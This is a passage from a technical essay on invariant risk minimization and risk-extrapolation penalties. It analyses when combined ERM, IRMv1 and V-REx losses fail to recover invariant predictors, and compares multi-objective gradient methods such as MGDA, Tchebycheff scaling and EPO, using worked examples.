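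Other evidence also suggests that fading is a shared problem. In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) extended the Colored MNIST experiment and found that IRMv1 performs better when the spurious correlation varies more between training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had encountered a related difficulty in sparsely sampled regions of a model's output, where they suspected that small differences between environments are hard to estimate with any method.

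The fading experiment can show only a limited amount about a third loss. It compares V-REx alone with IRMv1 alone, but justifying the combination requires comparing V-REx with and without IRMv1. It also uses $\alpha = 0.25$, where IRMv1 does not have the defect that led to the variance penalty. At $\alpha = 0.1$, falling back on IRMv1 would be much less attractive, since a strong IRMv1 penalty there leads towards the colour-dependent predictor.

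The two penalties could still be useful together because they differ in two ways. First, the V-REx penalty responds to changes in the mix of inputs, while IRM does not. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that V-REx outperformed IRM on three versions of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differ in their balance of classes, digits or shades of colour. Second, IRMv1 tolerates unequal noise between environments, which V-REx does not. However, adding IRMv1 does not cancel the V-REx penalty when the noise is unequal, and Jin (2024) argues that both penalties can miss the IRM solution in noisy environments.

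The case for adding the V-REx penalty to IRMv1 is therefore stronger than the case for adding IRMv1 to V-REx. The V-REx penalty repairs a proven defect in IRMv1. The case for adding IRMv1 rests mainly on one experiment with a partly mistaken explanation, and the PAIR paper's accuracy results add little support. On the modified Colored MNIST, V-REx alone came within the run-to-run spread of PAIR with all three losses. The wider record does not favour IRMv1 as a safe default either. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) states that penalty-based approximations of IRM, including IRMv1, often fail to outperform well-tuned ERM.

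## When the combined losses miss the invariant predictor

The recovery proof for the three losses depends on conditions that the two-bit environments satisfy but real data may not. In those environments, the label noise $\alpha$ is the same everywhere, there is only one spurious feature, and the losses are exact expectations. In some of the failures below, the invariant predictor stays on the Pareto front but strong penalties lead to a different solution. In others, it is no longer on the front, so no choice of weights or preferences can recover it.

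### Unequal noise

Unequal label noise gives an invariant predictor unequal risks, and so a positive V-REx penalty. Suppose $Y = X_1 + N$, where $X_1$ is Gaussian and the only input, and $N$ is independent noise with mean zero. In the first environment, $X_1$ has variance 2 and $N$ has variance 1. In the second, these variances are swapped. The best prediction in both is $\hat Y = X_1$, so this predictor is invariant and minimises the average risk. With the loss $\frac12 (f(X) - Y)^2$, its risk is half the noise variance, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 1 in the second. $Y$ has variance 3 in both environments, so a predictor that always outputs zero has a risk of 1.5 in both and a V-REx penalty of zero.

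| Predictor | $L_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ | $L_{\mathrm{IRM}}$ | $L_{\mathrm{VREx}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| $X_1$ if $\lvert X_1\rvert < 1.62$, otherwise 0 | 1.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Always zero | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

In a weighted sum, the zero predictor beats $X_1$ once the V-REx weight exceeds $(1.5 - 0.75)/0.0625 = 12$. The IRMv1 penalty cannot prevent this, because it is zero for both predictors. A flexible model can equalise the risks with a smaller increase in risk, as the middle row shows. Large values of $X_1$ are more common in the first environment, so ignoring them raises the risk more there, and at a cutoff of 1.62 both risks equal 1.23. This predictor beats $X_1$ once the V-REx weight exceeds about 7.6.

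$X_1$ stays on the Pareto front, since no predictor has a lower average risk. But the preference that Chen and colleagues use in most of their experiments leads training away from $X_1$, because it requires a V-REx penalty $10^{12}$ times smaller than the average loss, and the penalty at $X_1$ is only 12 times smaller.

Unequal noise does more harm when a spurious feature is available. Let $X_1$ have variance 1 in both environments, and let the noise in $Y$ have variance 1 in one and 2 in the other. Let a second input $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus independent noise of variance 1. For the predictor $w_1 X_1 + w_2 X_2$, the squared error includes the noise variance of $Y$ times $(w_2 - 1)^2$, so the risks are equal only if $w_2 = 1$. With $w_2 = 1$, risk is lowest at $w_1 = 0$. Requiring equal risk therefore favors $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, over $X_1$, its cause. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via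 Risk Extrapolation* derives this result for general coefficients.

The empirical risk, IRMv1 and V-REx losses are $(0.5, 2, 0)$ for $X_2$ and $(0.75, 0, 0.0625)$ for $X_1$. IRMv1 does help in this case, since it is the only loss on which $X_1$ is better. But $X_2$ still has the lower weighted sum when the V-REx weight exceeds about 32 times the IRMv1 weight.

The same paper tested REx on the linear regression tasks from the original IRM paper. When only the noise in the spurious inputs varied between environments, both REx and IRM recovered the causal weights well. When the noise in $Y$ varied, REx often did badly. In one such task, the mean squared error of the weights on the non-causal inputs was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting each environment's variance of $Y$ from its risk did not solve the problem. The first example above suggests a reason, since $Y$ has variance 3 in both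 environments and the correction therefore changes nothing. The right quantity to subtract is the variance of the noise alone, which is usually unknown.

### When equal risk is the right target

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that REx cannot distinguish underfitting from inherent noise, and so may force equally bad predictions everywhere. It argues that the same sensitivity to differences in risk protects against covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays fixed. Under pure covariate shift, every feature already satisfies IRM's invariance condition, so IRM has nothing to correct.

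A small example from the paper's appendix shows the benefit. Inputs are either costly, with probability $q$, or cheap, and a model has to guess which without any further information. Calling a cheap input costly incurs a loss $u$, and calling a costly one cheap incurs a loss $v$. If the model answers "cheap" with probability $p$, its risk is

$$R_q(p) = (1-p)(1-q)\,u + p\,q\,v.$$

With $u = 1$, $v = 3$ and training environments at $q = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$, the ERM predictor always outputs "cheap". Its risks are 0.3 and 0.6 in training but 2.7 in an environment with $q = 0.9$. The two training risks are equal only at $p = u/(u+v) = 0.25$, where the risk is 0.75 for every $q$. Equalising the training risks therefore gives the lowest worst-case risk, but a higher training risk than ERM.

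Kamath and colleagues give an example in which unequal risk across environments is a useful warning even though every candidate predictor is invariant. Two inputs take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. $X_1$ has the same distribution in every environment, while $X_2$ is zero with probability $\frac13 + 2\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ varies by environment between $-\frac16$ and $\frac13$. Their formula for the label makes $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1] = 0.3\,X_1$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_2] = 0.3\,X_2$ in every environment, so $0.3\,X_1$ and $0.3\,X_2$ are both invariant predictors. The first has a risk of 0.47 in every environment, while the second has a risk of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$ because $X_2$ predicts the label less well when it is often zero.

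If $\theta_e$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects $0.3\,X_2$, although the risk of this predictor can rise to almost 0.5 in other environments. The V-REx penalty can change which predictor is selected. For example, if the training environments have $\theta_e = -0.1$ and $\theta_e = -0.05$, the risks of $0.3\,X_2$ are 0.461 and 0.4655. The weighted sum is then lower for $0.3\,X_1$ if the V-REx weight exceeds about 1,300.

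The training losses alone do not distinguish this case from the first noise example. In both, the predictor with the lowest average risk is invariant but has unequal risks, and an alternative has equal, higher risks. Equalising the risks helps here because $X_2$ can become less informative in an unseen environment, while $X_1$ cannot. With unequal label noise, the extra noise raises every predictor's risk, so giving up a good predictor does not protect against it. Deciding whether to equalise the risks therefore requires outside knowledge of how environments can differ. Kamath and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about which notion of invariance is right.

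### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* analyses a model with any number of spurious features. Given a label $y = \pm 1$, the stable features $z_c$ are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, and the $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The parameters $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The observed input is an invertible function of all the features.

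When that function and the featurizer are both linear, the outcome depends on whether the number of training environments $m$ exceeds $d_e$:

- If $m > d_e$, every predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases.
- If $m \le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor.

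An example with $d_e = 2$ and $m = 2$ shows the failure. The classes are balanced, all variances are 1, and one stable feature $z_c$ has mean $y$. The spurious features $z_1$ and $z_2$ have means $(y, 0)$ in the first environment and $(0, y)$ in the second. Each is informative in only one environment, but their sum has mean $y$ and variance 2 in both, so it appears stable. The best predictor that uses this sum has log-odds $2z_c + z_1 + z_2$ and an error rate of 11.0% in both training environments, compared with 15.9% for the invariant predictor $2z_c$. In a test environment where the spurious means are $(-y, -y)$, the first predictor's error rate rises to 50%, while the invariant predictor's is unchanged.

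With a third training environment, the penalties on the sum would usually be positive. If the means there are $(y, y)$, for instance, the same predictor has an error rate of 5.1% and its best multiplier is 1.33 instead of 1, so both penalties become positive. When the variances are equal, a weighted sum of spurious features can avoid the penalties only if it has the same mean in every environment. This requires the vectors $\mu_e$ to lie on a common hyperplane, which is normally true of $d_e$ points in $d_e$ dimensions but not of $d_e + 1$.

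When there are far fewer environments than spurious features, a predictor can satisfy the constraint and beat the invariant predictor without using any stable feature. In simulations with unit variances, this remained possible until the number of environments reached about $d_e - d_c$, where $d_e$ is the number of spurious features and $d_c$ is the number of stable features. With 100 spurious and 10 stable features, that is about 90 environments.

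### Whether one predictor can defeat both penalties

In the example with two environments, the predictor $2z_c + z_1 + z_2$ has the same distribution given the label in both. Its risk is therefore the same in each environment, and its best multiplier is 1 in each. Both penalties are zero, as they are for the invariant predictor, but this predictor has lower average risk and so dominates the invariant one. Adding the V-REx penalty put the invariant predictor back on the Pareto front in the two-bit problem, but it does not do so here. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* shows in a corollary that when all environments have the same $\sigma_e^2$, the construction that makes IRM fail also has equal risks, and so a variance penalty of zero.

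If the variances $\sigma_e^2$ differ, the paper needs one construction against IRM and another against REx, and for linear predictors no single construction can defeat both. To see this, take balanced classes and log-odds of the form $f = a^\top z_c + b^\top z_e$. Given the label, $f$ is Gaussian with mean $y\,m_e$ and variance

$$s_e^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 \sigma_c^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 \sigma_e^2.$$

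The best multiplier for $f$ is $2m_e/s_e^2$, so a zero IRMv1 penalty means $2m_e = s_e^2$. The logistic risk then depends only on $s_e^2$ and falls as $s_e^2$ grows, so a zero V-REx penalty makes $s_e^2$ equal in all environments. If $\sigma_e^2$ differs between any two environments, this forces $b = 0$. Two environments are therefore enough, however many spurious features there are. This is a better argument for keeping both penalties than the fading experiment on Colored MNIST, because here each penalty rules out predictors that the other allows.

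The margin can be very small, though. If the spurious variance in the example is 1 in the first environment and 1.1 in the second, the predictor with log-odds $2z_c + 0.905z_1 + 0.995z_2$ has a zero IRMv1 penalty and error rates of 11.4% and 11.1%. With the error rate as the risk, a weighted sum is lower for the invariant predictor than for this one only when the V-REx weight exceeds roughly 15,000.

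Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two training environments are enough for exact IRM if inputs and labels take finitely many values and each probability is an analytic function of the environment's parameters, meaning one that a power series describes locally. This is compatible with the need for many environments because the proof assumes finitely many inputs, which can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways. A spurious grouping then appears invariant across two environments only by coincidence. With continuous features, there are infinitely many combinations, and one of them can fit the training environments exactly, as $z_1 + z_2$ did.

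Their guarantee for IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ is weaker because it requires a continuum of training environments. Without the analytic condition, even a continuum may not be enough for exact IRM. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous family of environments with a parameter between 0 and 1. Training on every environment whose parameter is below $\frac14$ still fails to identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole family.

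Nonlinear predictors are harder to exclude. The predictor from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that nearly solves the IRMv1 problem behaves differently in two regions. Near the training data, where $z_e$ lies within a certain distance of $\mu_e$ or $-\mu_e$ for some training environment, it uses only the stable features. Everywhere else it behaves like the ERM predictor. With unit variances and a radius of $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ for some $\epsilon > 1$, the fraction of training data outside the first region is at most

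$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

For $d_e = 100$ and $\epsilon = 2$, $p_\epsilon$ is less than four in a million. The IRM penalty shrinks in proportion to $p_\epsilon^2$, up to a factor that depends on the dimension and the means. The variance of the error rates is at most $p_\epsilon^2/4$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{-12}$. The same predictor therefore makes both penalties negligible, whether or not the variances are equal. But if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough in an environment far from all the training environments, the predictor's error rate there is above 97.5% minus a small correction.

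The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training finds it. A network that responds smoothly to its inputs may never learn such a sharp switch. The three losses barely distinguish this predictor from the invariant one, so the network would avoid it because of its architecture and optimizer.

### Finite samples

Sampling error makes even a stable feature look slightly unstable. Kamath and colleagues show that IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ finds the invariant predictor in the environments $(0.25, 0.1)$, $(0.25, 0.2)$ and $(0.25, 0.3)$. When they shifted the error rates by at most 0.005 to imitate a finite sample, giving $(0.245, 0.105)$, $(0.255, 0.195)$ and $(0.251, 0.302)$, IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ returned the zero predictor.

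IRMv1 with a finite weight is less fragile, but the same problem limits how large the weight can be. In the shifted environments, $0.5\,X_1$ has an average risk of 0.375, an IRMv1 penalty of $5.1 \times 10^{-5}$ and a V-REx penalty of $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$. The zero predictor has a risk of 0.5 and no penalty. It therefore has a lower combined loss than $0.5\,X_1$ if the IRMv1 weight exceeds about 2,400 or the V-REx weight exceeds about 7,400, and smaller weights are enough when both penalties are present.

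This limit can conflict with the need to suppress the spurious feature. In the modified task with $\alpha = 0.1$ and exact losses, a V-REx weight of 10,000 still left a small coefficient on colour. Now suppose that the measured label noise is 0.095 in one training sample and 0.105 in the other, a typical error with 3,600 examples per environment. Among predictors of the form $c\,X_1$, the ERM loss plus $\gamma$ times the V-REx penalty is lowest at

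$$c = \frac{0.8}{1 + 0.0002\,\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 10{,}000$ this gives $c = 0.27$ instead of 0.8, so the penalty that was too weak to remove colour completely now suppresses most of the shape signal. Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing the weight with the sample size at an appropriate rate. The tolerances that Chen and colleagues allow on the penalties serve a similar purpose, but someone still has to set them.

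Large networks can also satisfy the penalties by memorising their training data. Once a network fits every training label, the risk in each environment is close to zero, and so are its gradient and the differences between environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports this on Colored MNIST, where training with ERM alone eventually drove both penalties towards zero. Because a memorising network has all three losses near zero, it dominates almost every other predictor. The Pareto front on the training data then shrinks to nearly a single point, which leaves no meaningful trade-off to select with a preference vector. The two-bit proof does not cover this problem because it uses exact expectations, under which no predictor can fit the label noise.

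### More environments and more samples

Adding environments is the obvious response to the linear threshold, but each new environment needs enough data. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes a rule for the number of samples $n$ per environment:

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\chi}{2\epsilon^2 m} + \frac{\kappa\, d}{\epsilon\, c}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted excess training loss over each environment's own best classifier, and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of models is. The constant $c$ describes how clearly the classes separate, $\chi$ depends on the maximum loss and the desired confidence, and $\kappa$ is a logarithmic factor. Doubling the number of environments halves the first term, but no number of environments can bring the total below the second.

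The proof does not support this rule in the setting for which Zheng states it, where every environment can have a different best classifier. One step assumes that a single classifier trained on all the data fits it at least as well as separate classifiers trained for each environment, but the reverse is generally true.

A simple case contradicts the theorem behind the rule. In this case, colour is the only input, and red indicates one class in half of the environments and the other class in the rest. Any single classifier is wrong half of the time on average, but the theorem's bound on its excess loss goes to zero as environments and samples increase. The theorem holds if one classifier is best everywhere, but then the excess training loss is never positive, so the bound is not very informative. It is plausible that each environment needs a minimum number of samples, since a stable feature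 has to be distinguishable from sampling noise, but the theorem does not establish this.

Zheng's bound for unseen environments adds a term for the distance between the training and test distributions, which more samples do not reduce. In the original Colored MNIST problem with flipped colours, this term is at least 1.6. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound gives no guarantee for the kind of shift that IRM and REx address. The sample bound for PAIR does not provide one either, because it concerns how closely training approaches the preferred losses, and in the constructions above a predictor can have good losses without being invariant.

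Even with unlimited data, adding environments can reduce the information that the learned features carry about the label. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* that this information cannot increase as the set of environments grows, provided the features satisfy an invariance constraint exactly. Features that satisfy the constraint in a larger set of environments also satisfy it in any subset, so adding an environment can rule out candidate features but cannot introduce new ones.

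Their constraint requires the distribution of the features given the label to be the same in every environment, whereas IRM's requires the mean label given the features to be the same. In the first noise example, $X_1$ satisfies IRM's constraint but not theirs, because the mean of $X_1$ given $Y$ is $2Y/3$ in one environment and $Y/3$ in the other. The argument about removing candidates still applies to IRM, since a featurizer that is invariant across ten environments is also invariant across any five of them.

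Losing label information is not always harmful, since discarding colour is the aim in Colored MNIST. The theorem alone therefore cannot show that adding environments lowers test accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also report an experiment in which accuracy first rose and then fell as they added environments. But they held the training budget fixed, so each new environment left less training for the others, which may partly explain the fall.

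Exact invariance can exclude a useful feature that is stable in most environments but not all. If a measurement predicts a disease in the same way at nine hospitals and differently at a tenth, exact invariance across all ten excludes it, even for a future hospital that resembles the nine. Nguyen and colleagues address this by enforcing invariance only within groups of environments that the model learns during training. The three losses of IRMX don't group environments this way, so a user who wants to keep the measurement has to accept non-zero penalties.

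## Turning three losses into one training step

Gradient descent moves a network's parameters $\theta$ in one direction at each step, but IRMX has three gradients: $g_1$ for the ERM loss, $g_2$ for the IRMv1 penalty and $g_3$ for the V-REx penalty. These gradients often conflict. Chen and colleagues trained networks with ERM alone and compared the ERM gradient with the gradients of several invariance penalties. The cosine similarity, averaged over 50 epochs (passes through the training data), tended to be low for every penalty.

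The usual remedy is to combine the gradients with weights $\beta_i$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, d, \qquad d = \beta_1 g_1 + \beta_2 g_2 + \beta_3 g_3,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose the weights.

### What a weighted sum can reach

Weighted-sum IRMX keeps the weights fixed throughout training. Chen and colleagues object to it mainly because a weighted sum cannot reach the non-convex part of a Pareto front. An example with three solutions, each with an average loss and a single penalty, is enough to show this. The weighted sum is the average loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty.

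| Solution | Average loss | Penalty | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | $0.1 + 0.8\lambda$ |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | $0.4 + 0.6\lambda$ |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | $0.5$ |

All three are Pareto optimal. A has the lowest sum when $\lambda < 0.5$, and C has the lowest when $\lambda > 0.5$. B would need $\lambda > 1.5$ to beat A and $\lambda < 0.17$ to beat C, so it never has the lowest sum. On a plot of the two losses, B lies above the straight line from A to C, and no point above that line can have the lowest sum. A user who wants the lowest average loss with a penalty of at most 0.7 should get B, but tuning $\lambda$ only makes the solution jump from A to C.

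Mahapatra and Rajan (2021) note in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning* that if the set of attainable loss vectors is convex, every Pareto optimal point minimises some weighted sum of the losses. With neural networks, this set is not guaranteed to be convex. Chen and colleagues add that a third loss complicates the Pareto front, which they think makes the desired solution more likely to lie in a non-convex part.

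In the two-bit environments, however, the invariant predictor is a point like C, with both penalties at zero. A weighted sum can get arbitrarily close to such a point whatever the shape of the front. Let $P = L_{\mathrm{IRM}} + L_{\mathrm{VREx}}$, let $f^*$ have the lowest average loss among predictors with $P = 0$, and let $f_\lambda$ be a global minimiser of $L_{\mathrm{ERM}} + \lambda P$. The weighted sum at $f_\lambda$ is no higher than at $f^*$, so

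$$L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(f_\lambda) + \lambda P(f_\lambda) \le L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(f^*), \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad P(f_\lambda) \le \frac{L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(f^*) - \min_f L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(f)}{\lambda}.$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the penalties go to zero, while the average loss never exceeds that of $f^*$. If the losses are continuous and the minimisers stay in a bounded region, the minimisers can only converge to solutions of the constrained problem. In the modified two-bit task, the numerator of the bound is $0.180 - 0.156 = 0.024$, so at $\lambda = 10{,}000$ the two penalties add up to at most $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$.

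The front is also convex near the invariant predictor in that task. With V-REx as the only penalty, a small coefficient on colour lowers the average risk in proportion to the coefficient and raises the penalty in proportion to its square. To leading order, the front is

$$L_{\mathrm{VREx}} \approx 0.0083\,(0.18 - L_{\mathrm{ERM}})^2,$$

a parabola that a weighted sum can follow all the way to its end.

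The geometric objection therefore matters little in the ideal case, where Chen and colleagues prove that IRMX recovers the invariant predictor. It matters more once they allow small non-zero penalties to account for noise, because the desired solution may then lie in the middle of the front, like B.

The other difficulty is that gradient descent need not find a global minimum. Consider the predictors $f = uX_1$ in the modified task, which ignore colour and so have no V-REx penalty. Their weighted sum is

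$$\tfrac12\,(1 + u^2 - 1.6u) + 2\lambda\, u^2 (u - 0.8)^2.$$

The IRMv1 penalty is zero at $u = 0$ and at $u = 0.8$, and rises to a peak between them. If $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.1, the sum has a second local minimum near zero. At $\lambda = 100$ this minimum is at $u = 0.003$, and gradient descent with small steps ends there from any start below $u = 0.397$. The risk there is almost 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the invariant predictor. An untrained network often starts with outputs near zero, so a strong penalty from the first step can keep it there. A model that can also add a constant to its output can escape, because the point near zero is then a saddle point instead of a minimum.

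Training with ERM first avoids this trap because it brings $u$ close to 0.8 before the penalty applies. This does not require a new solver. Chen and colleagues also varied the length of the ERM phase when they tuned weighted-sum IRMX.

### Descending on every loss at once

Désidéri's multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), from 2012, chooses new weights at every step so that no loss rises. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, brought it to deep networks. The update is the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

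$$d^* = \arg\min_{d} \lVert d \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d = \sum_i \beta_i g_i, \quad \beta_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \beta_i = 1.$$

This vector satisfies $d^* \cdot g_i \ge \lVert d^* \rVert^2$ for every loss. If some gradient violated the inequality, shifting a little weight to that gradient would produce a shorter vector. A small step against $d^*$ therefore lowers all the losses, unless $d^*$ is zero. For the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$, the weights are 0.54 and 0.46, and $d^*$ is $(0.31, 0.46)$. Both losses fall at the rate 0.31, even though the gradients point partly against each other.

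When $d^* = 0$, no direction improves every loss to first order, so the algorithm stops. The current point is then called Pareto critical. Every Pareto optimal point in the interior of the parameter space is critical, but a critical point need not be Pareto optimal.

This makes MGDA a poor fit for IRMX. After complete ERM training, $g_1$ is zero, so MGDA can put all the weight on it and get $d^* = 0$. It then stays at the ERM predictor and never reduces the penalties. MGDA also stops at the zero predictor, where both penalties have zero gradient, even though the invariant predictor dominates it. Because MGDA uses the shortest weighted average, it also gives more weight to small gradients. If two gradients are perpendicular and one is 1,000 times longer, the longer one gets a weight of about one in a million, so a tiny penalty gradient can determine nearly the whole update.

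MGDA also has no input for the user's priorities. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) introduced reference vectors that divide the space of losses into sectors. Its method first moves the solution into the chosen sector and then reduces all the losses. Mahapatra and Rajan object that the solution can leave the sector during the second phase, and that the number of vectors needed to approximate a given preference grows exponentially with the number of losses. In their test on a synthetic problem with distant starting points, the method reached the Pareto front in only two of four runs.

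### Minimising the largest weighted loss

Worst-case, or Tchebycheff, scaling takes a preference vector $p$ and minimises the largest product of a loss and its preference:

$$\min_f \; \max_i \; p_i L_i(f).$$

With preferences of 1 for the average loss and $2/3$ for the penalty, the largest product is 0.53 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so this rule selects B.

Minimizing the largest product $p_i L_i(f)$ can select any Pareto optimal point $f^*$ whose losses are all positive. Setting $p_i = 1/L_i(f^*)$ makes every product at $f^*$ equal to 1. Any other solution whose largest product is at most 1 must be at least as good as $f^*$ on every loss, and since $f^*$ is Pareto optimal, its losses must be the same. This argument does not assume convexity.

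If a penalty is exactly zero at some point, however, $1/L_i$ is infinite there. The invariant predictor in the two-bit environments is such a point, so no finite preferences can make the products of preference and loss equal there. Preference-based methods therefore approach it only as the preferences for the penalties grow, just as weighted sums do as the penalty weights grow.

With Tchebycheff scaling, when one product is larger than the others, the update uses only that loss's gradient. This is a drawback in training because a step may lower that product but raise another, which then becomes the largest, and training can zigzag between them. For global minimisers with positive losses, the argument above contradicts Mahapatra and Rajan's claim that such methods cannot explore the front for all trade-offs. In a later version of their paper, *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning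 and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021), they make the more practical objection that training can start on the front and then leave it.

### Exact Pareto optimal search

Like Tchebycheff scaling, EPO looks for a Pareto optimal point where all the products $p_i L_i$ are equal, but it uses all the gradients to get there. In *Multi-Task Learning with User Preferences*, Mahapatra and Rajan (2020) describe this as gradient descent with controlled ascent, in which some losses may rise temporarily so that the solution can move along the Pareto front.

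For $k$ losses, EPO first turns the products into shares of their total and measures how far the shares are from equal:

$$s_i = \frac{p_i L_i}{\sum_j p_j L_j}, \qquad \mu = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \log(k\, s_i).$$

This $\mu$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shares and the uniform distribution. It is zero when all products are equal and at most $\log k$. The adjustment direction, which has one entry per loss, is

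$$a_i = p_i \big(\log(k\, s_i) - \mu\big).$$

$a$ is the gradient of $\mu$ with respect to the losses, up to a positive factor. A loss should fall if its entry in $a$ is positive and may rise if its entry is negative. Since $\sum_i a_i L_i = 0$, the entries have mixed signs unless the products are already equal.

Suppose the ERM, IRMv1 and V-REx losses are $(0.2, 0.001, 0.0001)$ and the preferences are $(1, 100, 10{,}000)$.

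| | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product $p_i L_i$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Share $s_i$ | 0.154 | 0.077 | 0.769 |
| $\log(3 s_i)$ | −0.773 | −1.466 | 0.836 |
| Adjustment $a_i$ | −1.18 | −188 | 4,247 |

The divergence is $\mu = 0.41$. The V-REx penalty is the furthest above its preferred level, so it is the only loss that the EPO step is meant to lower, even though it is by far the smallest of the three.

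EPO still has to convert this wish into a change of the network's parameters. Let $G$ be the matrix whose columns are the gradients. The ideal update would be $Ga$, but EPO restricts itself to weighted averages $G\beta$ and picks the one that agrees best with $Ga$, by solving a small linear program:

$$\max_{\beta \ge 0,\ \sum_i \beta_i = 1} (G\beta)^\top (Ga) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} (G\beta)^\top g_j \ge 0 & \text{for the loss with the largest product,} \\ (G\beta)^\top g_j \ge (Ga)^\top g_j & \text{for any other loss with } (Ga)^\top g_j \le 0. \end{cases}$$

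Loss $j$ falls at the rate $(G\beta)^\top g_j$. The first constraint keeps the worst loss from rising, and the second keeps every other loss from rising faster than it would under the ideal update. The program has only $k$ unknowns, so almost all the computation goes into the gradients.

In Chen and colleagues' appendix, this program has $a$ where it should have $Ga$, so it multiplies a vector with one entry per parameter by a vector with one entry per loss. The missing factor $G$ appears in Mahapatra and Rajan's condition for a balancing step, $a^\top G^\top d \ge 0$. The appendix's formula for $\mu$ also uses two losses instead of three, which would give three equal products a divergence of −0.41 instead of zero.

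In the example, suppose the coefficient on colour is the only trainable parameter, with gradients of $-0.2$ for the average loss, $0.0005$ for the invariance penalty and $0.002$ for the V-REx penalty. Raising the coefficient lowers the average loss but increases both penalties. The ideal update $Ga$ is 8.64. Only the two penalty gradients have the same sign as $Ga$, and the V-REx gradient is the larger, so the linear program puts all the weight on V-REx.

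| Method | Weights on the three gradients | Update $d$ | Coefficient on colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1, 1, 1 | −0.1975 | rises |
| Sum weighted by the preferences | 1, 100, 10,000 | 19.85 | falls |
| MGDA | 0.01, 0, 0.99 | 0 | unchanged |
| Tchebycheff scaling | 0, 0, 10,000 | 20 | falls |
| EPO | 0, 0, 1 | 0.002 | falls |

With a step size of 1, EPO lowers the coefficient by 0.002. The average loss rises to 0.2004, the V-REx penalty falls to 0.000096, and the divergence falls from 0.412 to 0.398. Here EPO moves in the same direction as Tchebycheff scaling and a suitably weighted sum. The methods differ later, when the products are closer to equal, because EPO then shifts weight to other losses while the weighted sum keeps its weights fixed. EPO's step is 10,000 times smaller than the Tchebycheff step because EPO's weights add up to 1. This is one plausible reason Chen and colleagues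 needed larger learning rates for PAIR.

A linear program has an optimum at a corner of its feasible region. At that corner, the number of non-zero weights is at most one more than the number of constraints that hold with equality, not counting $\beta \ge 0$ and the constraint on the sum of the weights. The weights can therefore jump from one step to the next.

A solution with equal products is not necessarily Pareto optimal. *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) points out, for a similar objective, that the gradient of the divergence vanishes wherever the preferences hold exactly, even at points off the Pareto front. EPO therefore has a second mode for balanced losses, which lowers all of them together. In *Pareto Domain Adaptation* (2021), a method built on EPO's linear program, the update in this mode approximates the plain average of the gradients.

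Mahapatra and Rajan later criticised their own adjustment direction because it takes a curved path to the preferred ratio. In their 2021 paper, they propose alternatives and replace the linear program with a quadratic one that allows negative weights. One alternative takes the shortest path, measured in raw loss units, which would be a questionable choice for IRMX. In the example above, the preferred ratio at an average loss of 0.2 requires an IRMv1 penalty of 0.002 and a V-REx penalty of 0.00002. The shortest path would mainly raise the IRMv1 penalty, by 0.001, and lower the V-REx penalty by only 0.00008, because the first gap is larger in absolute terms.

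### The two phases of PAIR

PAIR-o, the training half of PAIR, runs in two phases. In the descent phase, it minimises the ERM loss alone for a set number of epochs. In the balance phase, it repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of data from each training environment and compute the three losses.
2. Compute the gradient of each loss.
3. Compute $\mu$ and $a$ from the losses and the preference vector.
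4. Solve the linear program for the weights $\beta$.
5. Update the parameters by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, G\beta$.

Chen and colleagues added the descent phase as a separate stage, following common practice in out-of-distribution training. This phase differs from EPO's mode for lowering all losses together.

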